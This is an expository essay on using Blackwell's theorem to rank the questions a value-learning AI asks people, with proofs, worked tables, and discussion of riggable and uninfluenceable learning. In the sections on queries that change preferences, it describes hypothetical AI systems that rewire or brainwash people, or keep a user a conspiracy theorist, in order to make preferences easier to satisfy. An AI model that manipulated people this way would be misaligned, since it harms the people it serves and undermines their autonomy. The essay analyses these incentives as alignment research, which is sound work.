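The value claim covers every use anyone could make of the answers, but a designer can test it without foreseeing what a value learner will do with its knowledge, by checking the garbling claim, which is a single equation between tables. The designer and the agent don't need to share a prior. Expected payoffs depend on the prior only through the product of each θ value's prior probability and the payoff under that value, so changing the prior has the same effect as changing the payoffs. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) uses this to fold the prior into the payoffs from the start. Because the value claim covers all payoffs, if it holds for one prior that gives every value of θ positive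 probability, it holds for every prior.

A graph can show the attainability claim for the agent that delivers A or B and scores 1 for a match. Each point gives the agent's chance of success with people who prefer A, followed by its chance with people who prefer B. Without any information, the agent can reach only the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), by delivering A always, never or some fixed fraction of the time. With the emphatic question, it can also reach (0.9, 0.9) by doing what the person says, and (0.1, 0.1) by doing the opposite. Mixing these rules gives every point of the parallelogram with those four corners. The casual question gives a thinner parallelogram inside it, with (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2) replacing (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1).

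### From garbling to value

The proof in this direction works by simulation. Suppose $Q = PK$, and suppose someone has a good rule for using answers to $Q$. Write the rule as a matrix $D$ that gives the probability of each action after each answer. A person who has an answer to $P$ can first garble it with $K$ and then apply $D$. For each value of θ, the probabilities of the actions are then

$$P(KD) = (PK)D = QD,$$

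which are the same as for the person who used $Q$. The two people therefore have the same payoff profile, which proves the attainability claim. The expected payoff is the average of the profile, weighted by the prior, so the person with $P$ can always match the best that anyone can do with $Q$. This proves the value claim.

Usually the person with $P$ can do better by not garbling. In the delivery problem, simulating the casual question earns 0.8 and using the emphatic answer directly earns 0.9.

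### From value to garbling

The converse is harder to prove. When no such noise matrix exists, the proof must construct a decision problem in which $Q$ is better, and it uses a separating hyperplane to do so.

Suppose $Q$ is not a garbling of $P$. Consider the set of all tables $PM$, where $M$ is any noise matrix that produces answers with the same labels as $Q$'s. This set has no gaps or dents: a mixture of two garblings of $P$ is again a garbling of $P$, since

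$$\lambda PM + (1-\lambda)PM' = P\big(\lambda M + (1-\lambda)M'\big).$$

The set is also closed and bounded, and $Q$ lies outside it. A standard theorem of geometry then provides a flat surface with $Q$ strictly on one side and the whole set on the other. In terms of the tables, there are numbers $c_{\theta k}$, one for each cell, such that

$$\sum_{\theta,k} c_{\theta k}\, Q_{\theta k} \;>\; \sum_{\theta,k} c_{\theta k}\, (PM)_{\theta k} \qquad \text{for every noise matrix } M.$$

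These numbers define a decision problem. Let there be one action for each answer to $Q$, let the prior give every θ a positive probability $w_\theta$, and let action $k$ pay $c_{\theta k}/w_\theta$ when the target variable is θ. The left-hand side is then the expected payoff of someone who asks $Q$ and takes the action corresponding to the answer. Someone who asks $P$ can use any decision rule that gives the probability of each action after each answer. The matrix $M$ represents such a rule, so the right-hand side covers everything this person could do. So $Q$ is worth more than $P$ in this problem, and the value claim fails.

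In the running example, the hyperplane can have weights $c = 1$ in the two cells where the answer matches the preference and $c = 0$ in the others. The weighted sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for the emphatic question's table and at most 1.6 for any garbling of the casual question, so the emphatic question is not a garbling of the casual one. With equal priors, these weights describe the delivery problem up to a change of scale.

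Börgers and van Rooyen instead prove the converse with game theory. The converse is surprising because under the value claim, the holder of $P$ can use the answer differently in each decision problem, whereas the garbling claim requires a single noise matrix that works for all of them. In Börgers's version, one player chooses a table of losses and an opponent chooses how to garble $P$. The opponent wants the garbled experiment to lose no more than $Q$ when both players follow the same decision rule. The value claim guarantees that the opponent has a good reply to every table of losses. Because the game has an equilibrium, the opponent also has one garbling $PK$ that is good against all tables. If any entry of $PK$ were larger than the matching entry of $Q$, the first player could put a loss in that cell alone and win. So no entry is larger, and since the rows of $PK$ and $Q$ each add up to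 1, $PK = Q$.

### The martingale behind the spread

To see why a better experiment spreads the posteriors, imagine that an agent with an even prior receives the clerk's record first and the person's original answer afterwards. Suppose the record shows "A". The agent's probability that the person prefers A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With probability 7/8 the original answer turns out to be "A" as well, and the agent moves on to 0.9. With probability 1/8 it turns out to be "B", and the agent falls to 0.1. The average is

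$$\tfrac78 \times 0.9 + \tfrac18 \times 0.1 = 0.8,$$

the value from which the agent started this step. Once it has seen the original, the record makes no further difference, because the clerk's errors don't depend on the person's preference. The agent's opinions in the middle are therefore the posteriors from $Q$, and its final opinions are the posteriors from $P$.

The general case works in the same way. Let $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_k$ be the overall probabilities of answer $j$ to $P$ and answer $k$ to $Q$, and let $e_j$ and $f_k$ be the posteriors after them. Börgers shows that

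$$\sum_j t_{kj}\, e_j = f_k, \qquad \text{where } t_{kj} = \frac{\alpha_j K_{jk}}{\beta_k}.$$

Here $t_{kj}$ is the probability that the original answer was $j$, given that the record shows $k$. Mathematicians call such a joint distribution of the two posteriors a *coupling*. Each posterior from $Q$ equals the average of the posteriors from $P$ that follow it, so the sequence from prior to record to original is a martingale. The coupling is a way of comparing the two experiments, and this holds even if nobody asks both questions.

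A spread of this kind can't lower the value of any decision problem. Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, writes the value as the average of $v(q)$, where $q$ is the posterior and $v(q)$ is the payoff from the best action at that posterior. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line in $q$, and $v$ is the highest of these lines at every point, so it is convex. Splitting 0.8 into 0.9 and 0.1 while keeping the average posterior the same therefore cannot reduce the average of $v$. In the delivery problem $v(q) = \max(q, 1-q)$, which averages 0.9 with the emphatic question and 0.8 with the casual one. Tamuz also considers an agent that codes θ as 0 or 1, reports a number, and loses the square of its error. Its best report is $q$, which gives an expected payoff of $-q(1-q)$. This is −0.09 with the emphatic question and −0.16 with the casual one.

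Reading the coupling backwards recovers the noise matrix. When the agent ends at 0.9, it has passed through 0.8 seven eighths of the time and through 0.2 one eighth of the time, so the clerk's error rate is again 12.5%. Blackwell proved the general version of this step in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), using the fact that a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, is still a Markov chain when run in reverse.

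Later mathematicians extended the coupling beyond experiments. *Constructive Blackwell's Theorem*, by Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, traces the standard form to Volker Strassen, who proved in 1965 that a martingale links two distributions exactly when one is more spread out than the other. Existence proofs of this kind don't specify which noise produces a desired distribution. The paper gives an explicit method for finding it when the target variable varies along a line.

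### Who proved what

The idea of comparing experiments by what they make attainable came from Frederic Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman, whom Blackwell cites from a private communication. Blackwell added the comparison by garbling, calling one experiment "sufficient for" another when noise can turn the first into the second. In 1951 he proved that garbling implies attainability for any finite number of values of θ, but he proved the converse only for two values and left the general case open.

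For two values, Blackwell builds the spread in steps. He starts with the less dispersed distribution and repeatedly picks two points, splitting each posterior that lies between them across the two while keeping the average fixed. A martingale theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that these steps converge, and Blackwell chooses them so that the limit is the more dispersed distribution. Sherman pointed out to him that *Inequalities*, the 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, already contained, in another form, the case with finitely many answers.

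Blackwell (1953) reports in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that Sherman and Charles Stein each proved the finite version above in 1951, showing that the two comparisons are equivalent whenever the experiments have finitely many outcomes. Blackwell's paper gives a new proof and removes that restriction, so the result is often named after all three.

### Asking more than once

A query policy usually consists of a series of questions. Blackwell proved that if one experiment ranks above another, then several independent runs of the first rank above the same number of independent runs of the second. "Independent" means that, once θ is fixed, the answer to one question doesn't affect the answer to the next. This lets us garble the answers one by one.

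He applied this to choosing whom to sample. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose 10% of a population have a rare trait and 30% have a common one. A researcher wants to know whether the traits are unrelated, in which case 3% of people have both, or linked so that 6% do. The researcher can sample people with the rare trait and check for the common one, or the reverse.

| Whom to sample | Chance of "yes" if unrelated | Chance of "yes" if linked |
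|---|---|---|
| People with the rare trait | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| People with the common trait | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Changing two out of every three "yes" answers in the top row to "no" gives the bottom row, so sampling people with the common trait is a garbling of sampling people with the rare one. Blackwell also allowed the researcher to sample people who lack a trait, and found that the rarest of the four groups is always the best to sample. He added, without giving the proof, that choosing each group based on earlier answers does no better than sampling the rarest group throughout. A value learner in a comparable position would do best to keep asking the same kind of question, whatever it planned to do with the answers.

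Long records of answers also contain a lot that is irrelevant to θ. A *statistic* is anything computed from the data, and it is *sufficient* if it keeps all the information about θ. Van Rooyen uses Blackwell's terms to define a statistic as sufficient if observing it alone is equivalent to observing the full data, meaning that each is a garbling of the other.

Suppose an agent asks the emphatic question of three people who share the same preference and answer independently. There are eight possible records. The number of "A" answers is a sufficient statistic, and showing this takes two steps:

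1. The count is a garbling of the record, because anyone with the record can work out the count. The "noise" here contains no randomness at all.
2. The record is a garbling of the count. If the count is 2, the record is AAB, ABA or BAA, with probability 1/3 each, whichever preference the people share. Someone who knows only the count can therefore pick one of the three at random and obtain a record with exactly the right probabilities.

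The second step requires those probabilities to be the same for every θ, since otherwise the random pick would not count as noise. This is the textbook definition of sufficiency, which requires that the distribution of the rest of the data, given the statistic, not depend on θ. By the theorem, no decision maker loses anything by keeping the count and discarding the order.

With an even prior, a count of 2 gives a posterior of 0.081/(0.081 + 0.009) = 0.9, the same as a single "A". Blackwell showed that the posterior is a sufficient statistic, so one can replace any experiment with an equivalent one whose outcome is the posterior. The spread claim can therefore ignore what the answers are called. For example, reversing the labels changes nothing, because the emphatic question and its reversal both produce posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1.

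### Free information never lowers expected utility

The best-known consequence of this theory is that a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation, such as asking a question, before it decides. The statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof of this in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the argument and its history.

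In Blackwell's framework the result follows at once. An agent that doesn't ask is in the same position as one that asks and then replaces every answer with a blank. Blanking is a garbling, so it can't be worth more than the answers. Good's direct proof is almost as short. Let $w_\theta$ be the prior probability of θ and $u_{\theta a}$ the utility of action $a$ under θ. An agent that doesn't ask can expect

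$$\max_a \sum_\theta w_\theta u_{\theta a} = \max_a \sum_j \sum_\theta w_\theta P_{\theta j} u_{\theta a},$$

where the two sides are equal because the probabilities of the answers $j$ add up to 1 for each θ. An agent that asks can choose a different action after each answer, so it can expect

$$\sum_j \max_a \sum_\theta w_\theta P_{\theta j} u_{\theta a}.$$

Choosing the best action for each answer gives a total at least as high as choosing one action for all of them. The two totals are equal only if a single action is best after every possible answer. For example, an agent that is 95% sure that the person prefers A gains nothing from the emphatic question. Even after hearing "B", it gives A a probability of 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68, so it delivers A.

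Others found this before Good. Torsell shows that Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, made a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note unpublished in his lifetime. Leonard Savage gave an independent proof in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The observation is free, including any delay or effort.
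- The agent maximises expected utility now and expects to do so after it hears the answer.
- It will update by Bayes's rule, using the same probabilities $P_{\theta j}$ to interpret the answers as it now uses to predict them.
- Asking doesn't change θ, the available actions or their consequences.
- One utility table, $u_{\theta a}$, applies both to the choice of whether to ask and to the choice of what to do afterwards.

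Each of these assumptions can fail when an AI questions people. Armstrong's cake-or-death agent, for instance, violates the assumption about prediction and interpretation, because the agent is certain what the reply will be but gives that reply no weight until hearing it.

### Two different martingales

An unriggable learning process and a Bayesian learner both produce martingales, and it is easy to confuse the two. Let $q$ be the agent's final estimate that A is the right goal, and let $p$ be its estimate at the start. With two possible goals, unriggability requires that the estimate keep its average under every policy:

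$$E[q] = p.$$

This condition does not mention θ. The posteriors in Blackwell's theorem satisfy a stronger condition, which ties the estimate to the fact it is about:

$$\Pr(\theta = A \mid q) = q.$$

When a Bayesian learner with the right table ends at $q = 0.9$, the person prefers A nine times out of ten. In general, $\Pr(\theta = A \mid q) = q$. Averaging both sides over $q$ gives $\Pr(\theta = A) = E[q]$, so if the learner starts from the right prior, the average of $q$ equals that prior. The average can also equal the prior when the individual values of $q$ are wrong. With the randomising robot and the face-value rule, the average of $q$ is still ½, but the person prefers A only half the time when $q$ is 1.

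The table compares the face-value estimate with the Bayesian posterior, starting from an even prior.

| Option | Face-value estimate of A after "A" / after "B" | Bayesian posterior for A after "A" / after "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask casually | 1 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| Ask emphatically | 1 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.1 |
| Rewire at random | 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Rewire to the opposite | 1 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.9 |

The face-value estimates are as spread out as estimates with an average of ½ can be. They are the same in every row, and they match the posteriors from a perfect experiment that reveals θ. Someone who applied the spread claim to them would conclude that the coin reveals everything about the person, and would rank it above an honest emphatic question with posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1. The coin's Bayesian posteriors don't spread at all, so it belongs at the bottom of the ranking.

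The equivalence between spread and value depends heavily on Bayes's rule. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, studied rules that systematically distort the correct posterior and found that a Blackwell-style match between information and value holds only under rules that become Bayes's rule when the beliefs are relabeled. The face-value rule isn't even a consistent distortion. When the correct posterior for A is 0.9, this rule makes the agent certain of A if the question was honest and certain of B if a robot reversed the answer.

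To compare query policies by spread, one therefore has to compute the posteriors from the probabilities of the answers given θ and ignore how confident the agent becomes.

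## Choosing the fact that the answers should reveal

We have to choose θ before we can calculate the probability of an answer given θ. Blackwell's theory takes θ as given, but a different choice of θ can reverse a ranking. Take the child who can question only one parent, and suppose again that all four pairs of answers are equally likely. The table gives the probability of hearing "banker" for each value of five possible target variables.

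| Target variable θ and its values | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Better question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's view: banker, doctor | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | Mother |
| Father's view: banker, doctor | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | Father |
| Both views: BB, BD, DB, DD | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Unranked |
| Number of parents for banking: 2, 1, 0 | 1, ½, 0 | 1, ½, 0 | Equal |
| Whether the parents agree: yes, no | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | Equal, both useless |

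When θ is the pair of views, the mother is equally likely to say "banker" in BB and in BD. Adding noise to her answers can't make them differ between those two cases, but the father's answers do differ, so asking him is not a garbling of asking her. The same argument with BB and DB shows that asking her is not a garbling of asking him. Each question is better for some decision. For example, asking the mother is better when the task is to guess her view.

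Armstrong and colleagues chose the mother as the authority in their gridworld. The designer of a real value learner has to make the same kind of choice, usually with less information.

### Queries that change θ

Blackwell's theorem requires the two experiments it compares to be about the same unknown, θ, so a query that alters θ violates this condition. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states the condition in terms of communication channels, which must have a common input.

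Consider again the robot that rewires people at random, so that each person sincerely prefers whatever the coin picked. If θ is the person's preference after the rewiring and they report it without error, the answer reveals θ perfectly, and the robot ranks above the emphatic question, which is right only 90% of the time. If θ is the preference the person had beforehand, the robot is at the bottom of the ranking. When θ is the later preference, an agent can also gain from a query that teaches it nothing. For example, if A is cheaper to deliver, the agent can make everyone prefer A. Such a query is valuable because it changes θ, and the theorem covers only what a query reveals.

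Even a perfectly predictable change to θ makes a difference. In an example that Rauh and colleagues give in abstract form, people who prefer B always say so, while people who prefer A say so 90% of the time. Suppose a robot swaps everyone's preference before the question. The answer "A" then proves that the person originally preferred B, whereas without the swap it proves that the person preferred A. Adding noise to the answers from one query can't reproduce what the other reveals, so neither query is a garbling of the other. The robot that reverses people's answers caused no such problem, because a learner who knows about the reversal can undo it.

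### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

An uninfluenceable learning process seems to solve this problem, because it has a fixed fact to discover by definition. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process $\rho$ with a prior $\xi$, there is a process $\rho'$ with a prior $\xi'$ over a possibly larger set of environments, such that:

- whatever the agent does, it makes each observation with the same probability under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$;
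- after every complete history, $\rho$ and $\rho'$ deliver the same average reward function;
- $\rho'$ is uninfluenceable.

The value of a policy depends on the learning process only through that average, so the two processes make the same policies optimal.

The child with four equally likely answer pairs shows how the construction works. The child starts with the average $\tfrac12(R_B + R_D)$. Hearing "banker" from either parent moves this to $R_B$, a shift of $\tfrac12(R_B - R_D)$. Hearing "doctor" shifts it by the same amount in the other direction. Now give each environment a reward function equal to the starting average plus the shifts for both parents' answers, including the one the child never hears:

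$$\mu_{BB}:\ \tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D, \qquad \mu_{BD},\ \mu_{DB}:\ \tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D, \qquad \mu_{DD}:\ \tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B.$$

To check one case, suppose the mother says "banker". That leaves $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$, which are equally likely, and the average is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B,$$

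just as under the face-value rule. With the scores used earlier, 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, the two environments are worth 14.5 and 5.5, which average 10.

The father's unheard answer is as likely to add a shift as to subtract one, so it contributes nothing to the average. In the general proof, unriggability guarantees that the shifts from unheard answers average zero, and the new prior makes the answers to different questions independent. The agent can't notice the change of prior because it takes only one action at each step and never sees what the other actions would have produced.

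The fact that this process discovers is strange, though. If both parents favour medicine, the "true" reward function is $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$, which counts success in banking against the child. Neither parent believes this. The construction uses these weights because they make the averages correct.

### The ghost in the parents

Armstrong gives a more vivid counterpart for the same example, in which a ghost has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child decides which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own opinion. There are only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might hold. If they are equally likely, the child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, as before.

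Let θ be the ghost's opinion. The answer to either question now reveals θ perfectly. The father's answer gave no information about the mother's view, but he is now as good a source as possible. The probability of everything the child can observe is unchanged, so nothing in the record of the conversation could show that the ghost isn't there.

A designer who may choose θ after seeing the queries can therefore justify any one of them by letting θ be the answer it was going to produce. For example, the robot that rewires people at random reveals θ perfectly if θ is the way its coin was going to land. Justifying several queries with the same θ is a little harder, because each answer must have the same probability under every query. The two parents here meet that condition. They would not if the mother were sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", because no single opinion could produce both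 answers. Blackwell's order rules out bad queries only if the designer fixes θ before seeing them and has independent reasons for the choice.

The two stories do differ in what would have happened otherwise. In the ghost story, a child who hears "banker" from its mother would have heard the same from its father. In the original story, the father would have said it only half the time. Armstrong uses this difference in the post *uninfluenceable agents*, where an agent can either wait for a human to confirm its reward function or pick one at random. A process that learns only from the human counts as uninfluenceable, but one that also learns from the random pick doesn't. To qualify, it would need a world in which the outcome was settled from the start, and any such world differs from the real one in what would have happened under the other choice.

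### What a diary reveals

Evidence from outside the conversation can also distinguish the stories. Finding the mother's diary before asking changes the forecast only for her answer. This makes the process riggable, so the theorem no longer applies. Finding the ghost's diary would change the forecasts for both parents' answers equally, because those answers have a common cause, so the process would stay unriggable.

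Armstrong concludes that a learning process is uninfluenceable if it stays unriggable under extra information. Designers can use this to test whether several queries reveal the same θ. If they do, independent evidence about θ should change the forecasts for all of them. The random robot fails this test when its answer depends only on the coin, because a diary in which the person describes their preferences doesn't change the forecast for the coin.

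A fact can pass the test without being relevant to human values. The number of pulsars in the Milky Way, for example, would pass. The designer still needs a θ that is about the person, and there are three main candidates.

### Preferences before contact

The simplest candidate is what the person wanted before the AI first spoke to them. No query can change the past, so the condition of a common θ holds automatically. This choice also guards against influence that rules about acceptable methods would miss. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether anything is wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with, and then whether anything is wrong with brainwashing people into obedience. Hardly anyone objects to the conversation, but a capable enough AI might be able to brainwash people through one.

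The main objection is that people can have good reasons to change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, initially wants. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at first, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Once the chatbot knows his original view, asking whether he has changed his mind reveals nothing more about this θ. Worse, if Bob, the man whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, is already one when he starts using it, the system will work to keep him that way and pull him back even if he recovers by himself.

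Serving initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change people, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he hates it. The assistant best satisfies his initial preferences by pushing him into that life and keeping him there.

### Answers under a default policy

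The second candidate is what the learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed some fixed default policy $\pi_0$. This is the counterfactual construction from the gridworld experiment, which Armstrong and colleagues define in general by

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

For each environment $\mu$, one applies the original learning process $\rho$ to every history that the default policy could produce, and averages the results. The agent then uses its real history only to work out which environment it is in. The resulting learning process is always uninfluenceable, however bad $\rho$ was.

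If the default is to ask the mother, the correct reward function is $R_B$ in $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ and $R_D$ in the other two environments. If the child instead asks its father and hears "banker", the remaining environments are $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DB}$, so $R_B$ has probability ½. The formula defines θ as the mother's view and gives the father's answer no weight.

Choosing θ now means choosing a default, and the default's mistakes become part of θ. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer A or B, and the default is to ask them the emphatic question, which they answer wrongly 10% of the time. Then θ is the answer they would give, right or wrong. The emphatic question always matches θ, so it ranks above a long interview that establishes the person's real preference without error, which would match θ only 90% of the time.

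Armstrong suggests two natural defaults, doing nothing and following a policy whose only aim is to learn. The second could be dangerous if nothing limits what the agent does in order to learn. Carroll and colleagues examine a default similar to the first, in which the system judges events by the preferences people would have developed without it. This lets Charlie change his mind. But the system no longer aims to help people do better than they would have alone, which may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. This default also doesn't resolve the case of the reluctant poet.

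### Considered preferences

People often agree on reflection that a hasty answer was wrong, so a third candidate is the preference that someone would hold after careful thought. A commenter on the post *simplified explanation of stratification* proposed a precise version. Suppose that, without interference, a person's opinion about what they value is converging on some answer $u^*$. An action $a$ then helps them learn if it makes them more confident of $u^*$ than they would be had the AI done nothing:

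$$P_H(u^* \mid a) > P_H(u^* \mid \text{no action}).$$

An AI that leads someone towards a different conclusion is manipulating them, however gently. No query can alter $u^*$, because $u^*$ is defined by what happens without the AI. In practice, someone has to find out where the person's reflection would have ended, even though that reflection never took place.

There may not be a single end point. In the comments on *uninfluenceable agents*, one participant described the pessimistic view that people construct their ultimate values through reflection over time, so a model that treats those values as an existing cause of behaviour will learn the wrong ones. Another replied that the values are already implicit in the algorithm the brain is running, and asked why anyone should care now how a long reflection turns out if the values appear only at its end. The first participant then distinguished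 two kinds of value. Narrow values, such as having a nice time or staying in control of one's AI systems, exist now and can include caring about how one's reflection goes. Ambitious values, about how the universe should be in the long run, don't yet exist in a coherent form. This distinction helps with choosing θ, because a narrow value can serve as a target variable that exists before the first question, while an ambitious one needs a description of the reflection that produces it.

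Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, judge an interaction from the person's viewpoint at the end of it. They set a limit on how strongly that person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative. The final viewpoint alone would be a poor θ, since the queries may have produced it. Carroll and colleagues describe final preferences as giving a system carte blanche to influence people, because the evaluations of earlier selves no longer count. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, including on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs.

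### Preferences that people construct when asked

All three candidates assume that there is something for the answers to reveal. Armstrong's *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* begins with a 1950 survey of Americans. In it, 36% agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. When the interviewer first asked about American journalists reporting from the Soviet Union, 73% agreed. If the two groups were comparable, the order of the questions determined the answer for at least 37% of people.

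Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask what these people really believed. His post *Learning values, or defining them?* contrasts two questions. Whether a teapot is orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars has a definite answer, even if nobody ever learns the answer. Whether Argentina properly beat England in the 1986 World Cup, after Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal, depends on what one means by winning, so more evidence won't settle it. He argues that many methods meant to discover a person's true reward function define one instead, and that we should judge them as definitions.

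In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects among the people whose ratings train language models. They searched two public datasets for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. Scores on a 100-point scale differed by at least 15 points for 136 of 683 pairs in one dataset and 240 of 673 in the other. One person rated the same routine greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

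Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which a person had given clearly different scores to identical items. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These proportions don't show how common either problem is, because the cases were selected for inconsistency and the classifications rest on the researchers' reading of the content. The inconsistencies still matter for training, since dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation.

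Ghafouri and colleagues still accept that people have stable preferences in many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response. They expect a genuine preference to persist over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, and predict what the person does. A designer can use these tests to decide which questions have a θ. But answers can pass the tests and reveal a different θ from the intended one. For example, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may answer consistently while revealing nothing about whether a response is emotionally supportive.

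If an answer depends on the question's wording, θ can be the pair of answers that the person would give to two wordings. Each wording then reveals one half of the pair and, as with the parents, neither ranks above the other. Alternatively, θ can be a tendency, such as choosing A over B in 75% of settings. Ghafouri and colleagues find this reasonable for constructed preferences, but not for someone who has no opinion or who is reacting to the order of presentation.

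The designer can't make this choice by mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues show that the same formal model can describe harmful or beneficial influence, depending on the situation it is taken to represent. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one accepts a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that criterion. Kanwal and Tran object that it would often recommend inaction in real situations too, and they regard some influence as inevitable. They may be right about how an AI should behave, but anyone who wants to rank its questions with Blackwell's theorem still needs a θ that the questions don't change.

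### Merging values of θ

The designer also has to decide how finely to divide θ. Merging some of its values looks harmless, since it seems only to discard detail. Rauh and colleagues have a numerical example in which it isn't, and we can restate it in terms of preferences. Suppose 3/8 of people strongly prefer A, 3/8 mildly prefer A and 1/4 prefer B. Asked which they want, the strong supporters of A always say "A", the mild ones say "A" a third of the time, and the rest always say "B". The table $C$ below has one row for each group, in that order. Someone who ignores the difference between strong and mild support will find that people who prefer A say so two thirds of the time. Using that figure for both groups gives the table $M$:

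$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac23 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac23 & \tfrac13 \\ \tfrac23 & \tfrac13 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$M$ is not a garbling of $C$, although one would expect it to be. To match the top row, the noise would have to keep an answer of "A" two thirds of the time, and to match the bottom row, it could never change a "B". Mild supporters would then end up with "A" only 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of the time, but the figure in $M$ is 2/3.

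By Blackwell's theorem, $M$ must be better for some decision. Suppose an agent earns 1 for giving A to a mild supporter or B to someone who prefers B, and always earns 0 for strong supporters. Following $M$'s answers earns it 3/8 × 2/3 + 1/4 = 1/2 on average, while with $C$ it can average at most 3/8. Yet by the usual measure, $C$'s answers reduce uncertainty about θ by about 0.66 bits and $M$'s by only 0.31.

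In an online discussion of the example, a commenter who worked through these matrices saw no real paradox. $C$ describes how the answers come about, while $M$ describes a different world, in which the strength of a preference has no effect on the answer. Comparing the two therefore amounts to asking which world one would rather be in. If strength had no effect, the two matrices would be identical. This is a good reply, and it identifies a mistake that a designer could make. An agent that plans with $M$ when the answers come from $C$ expects 1/2 and gets 3/8.

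The tables can also belong to two real questions, as in Rauh and colleagues' version. The two questions have identical tables and look interchangeable if θ only distinguishes A from B, but neither is a garbling of the other when θ distinguishes all three groups. As the commenter also explained, a payoff that depends on how strongly someone prefers A can't be written down when θ has only the values A and B, so the ranking for the merged θ doesn't apply to it.

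Merging also makes some of the table's entries depend on the prior. The figure of 2/3 holds only because strong and mild supporters are equally common. Similarly, when θ is the number of parents who favour banking, the entry for a single parent is ½ only because the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely.

A ranking for a finely divided θ carries over to a coarser one. If $Q = PK$, then averaging the rows of $P$ and $Q$ with the same weights gives merged tables related by the same noise matrix $K$. The converse fails, as the two questions about A and B show. A designer should divide θ finely enough to express every payoff that matters, but no further, since each extra distinction can leave more pairs of questions unranked.

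## Testing whether one query policy garbles another

Once a designer has fixed θ, comparing two questions is a matter of calculation:

1. List the values of θ and the possible answers to each question. "Not sure" and silence count as answers.
2. Estimate the tables $P$ and $Q$ by finding how often people with each value of θ give each answer.
3. Look for a noise matrix $K$ such that $PK = Q$. Its entries must be at least 0, and each row must add up to 1.
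4. Swap $P$ and $Q$ and repeat step 3.

If a suitable $K$ exists in one direction only, then by Blackwell's theorem the question whose answers $K$ garbles is better for every purpose. If it exists in both directions, the questions are equivalent. If it exists in neither, they are unranked.

Step 3 is a linear programme, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such problems quickly, and Rauh and colleagues count this one as computationally easy. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture with Python code, works through an example that we can read as two versions of a question. The first version allows "A", "not sure" and "B", in that order, while the second forces a choice:

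$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $PK = Q$, so tossing a coin for everyone who isn't sure turns the version with three answers into the forced choice. The lecture's code searches for the $K$ that brings the two sides closest together. From $P$ to $Q$ it leaves a gap of about five billionths, which is rounding error. The smallest gap it finds from $Q$ to $P$ is 0.14, so no noise can turn the forced choice back into the version with three answers.

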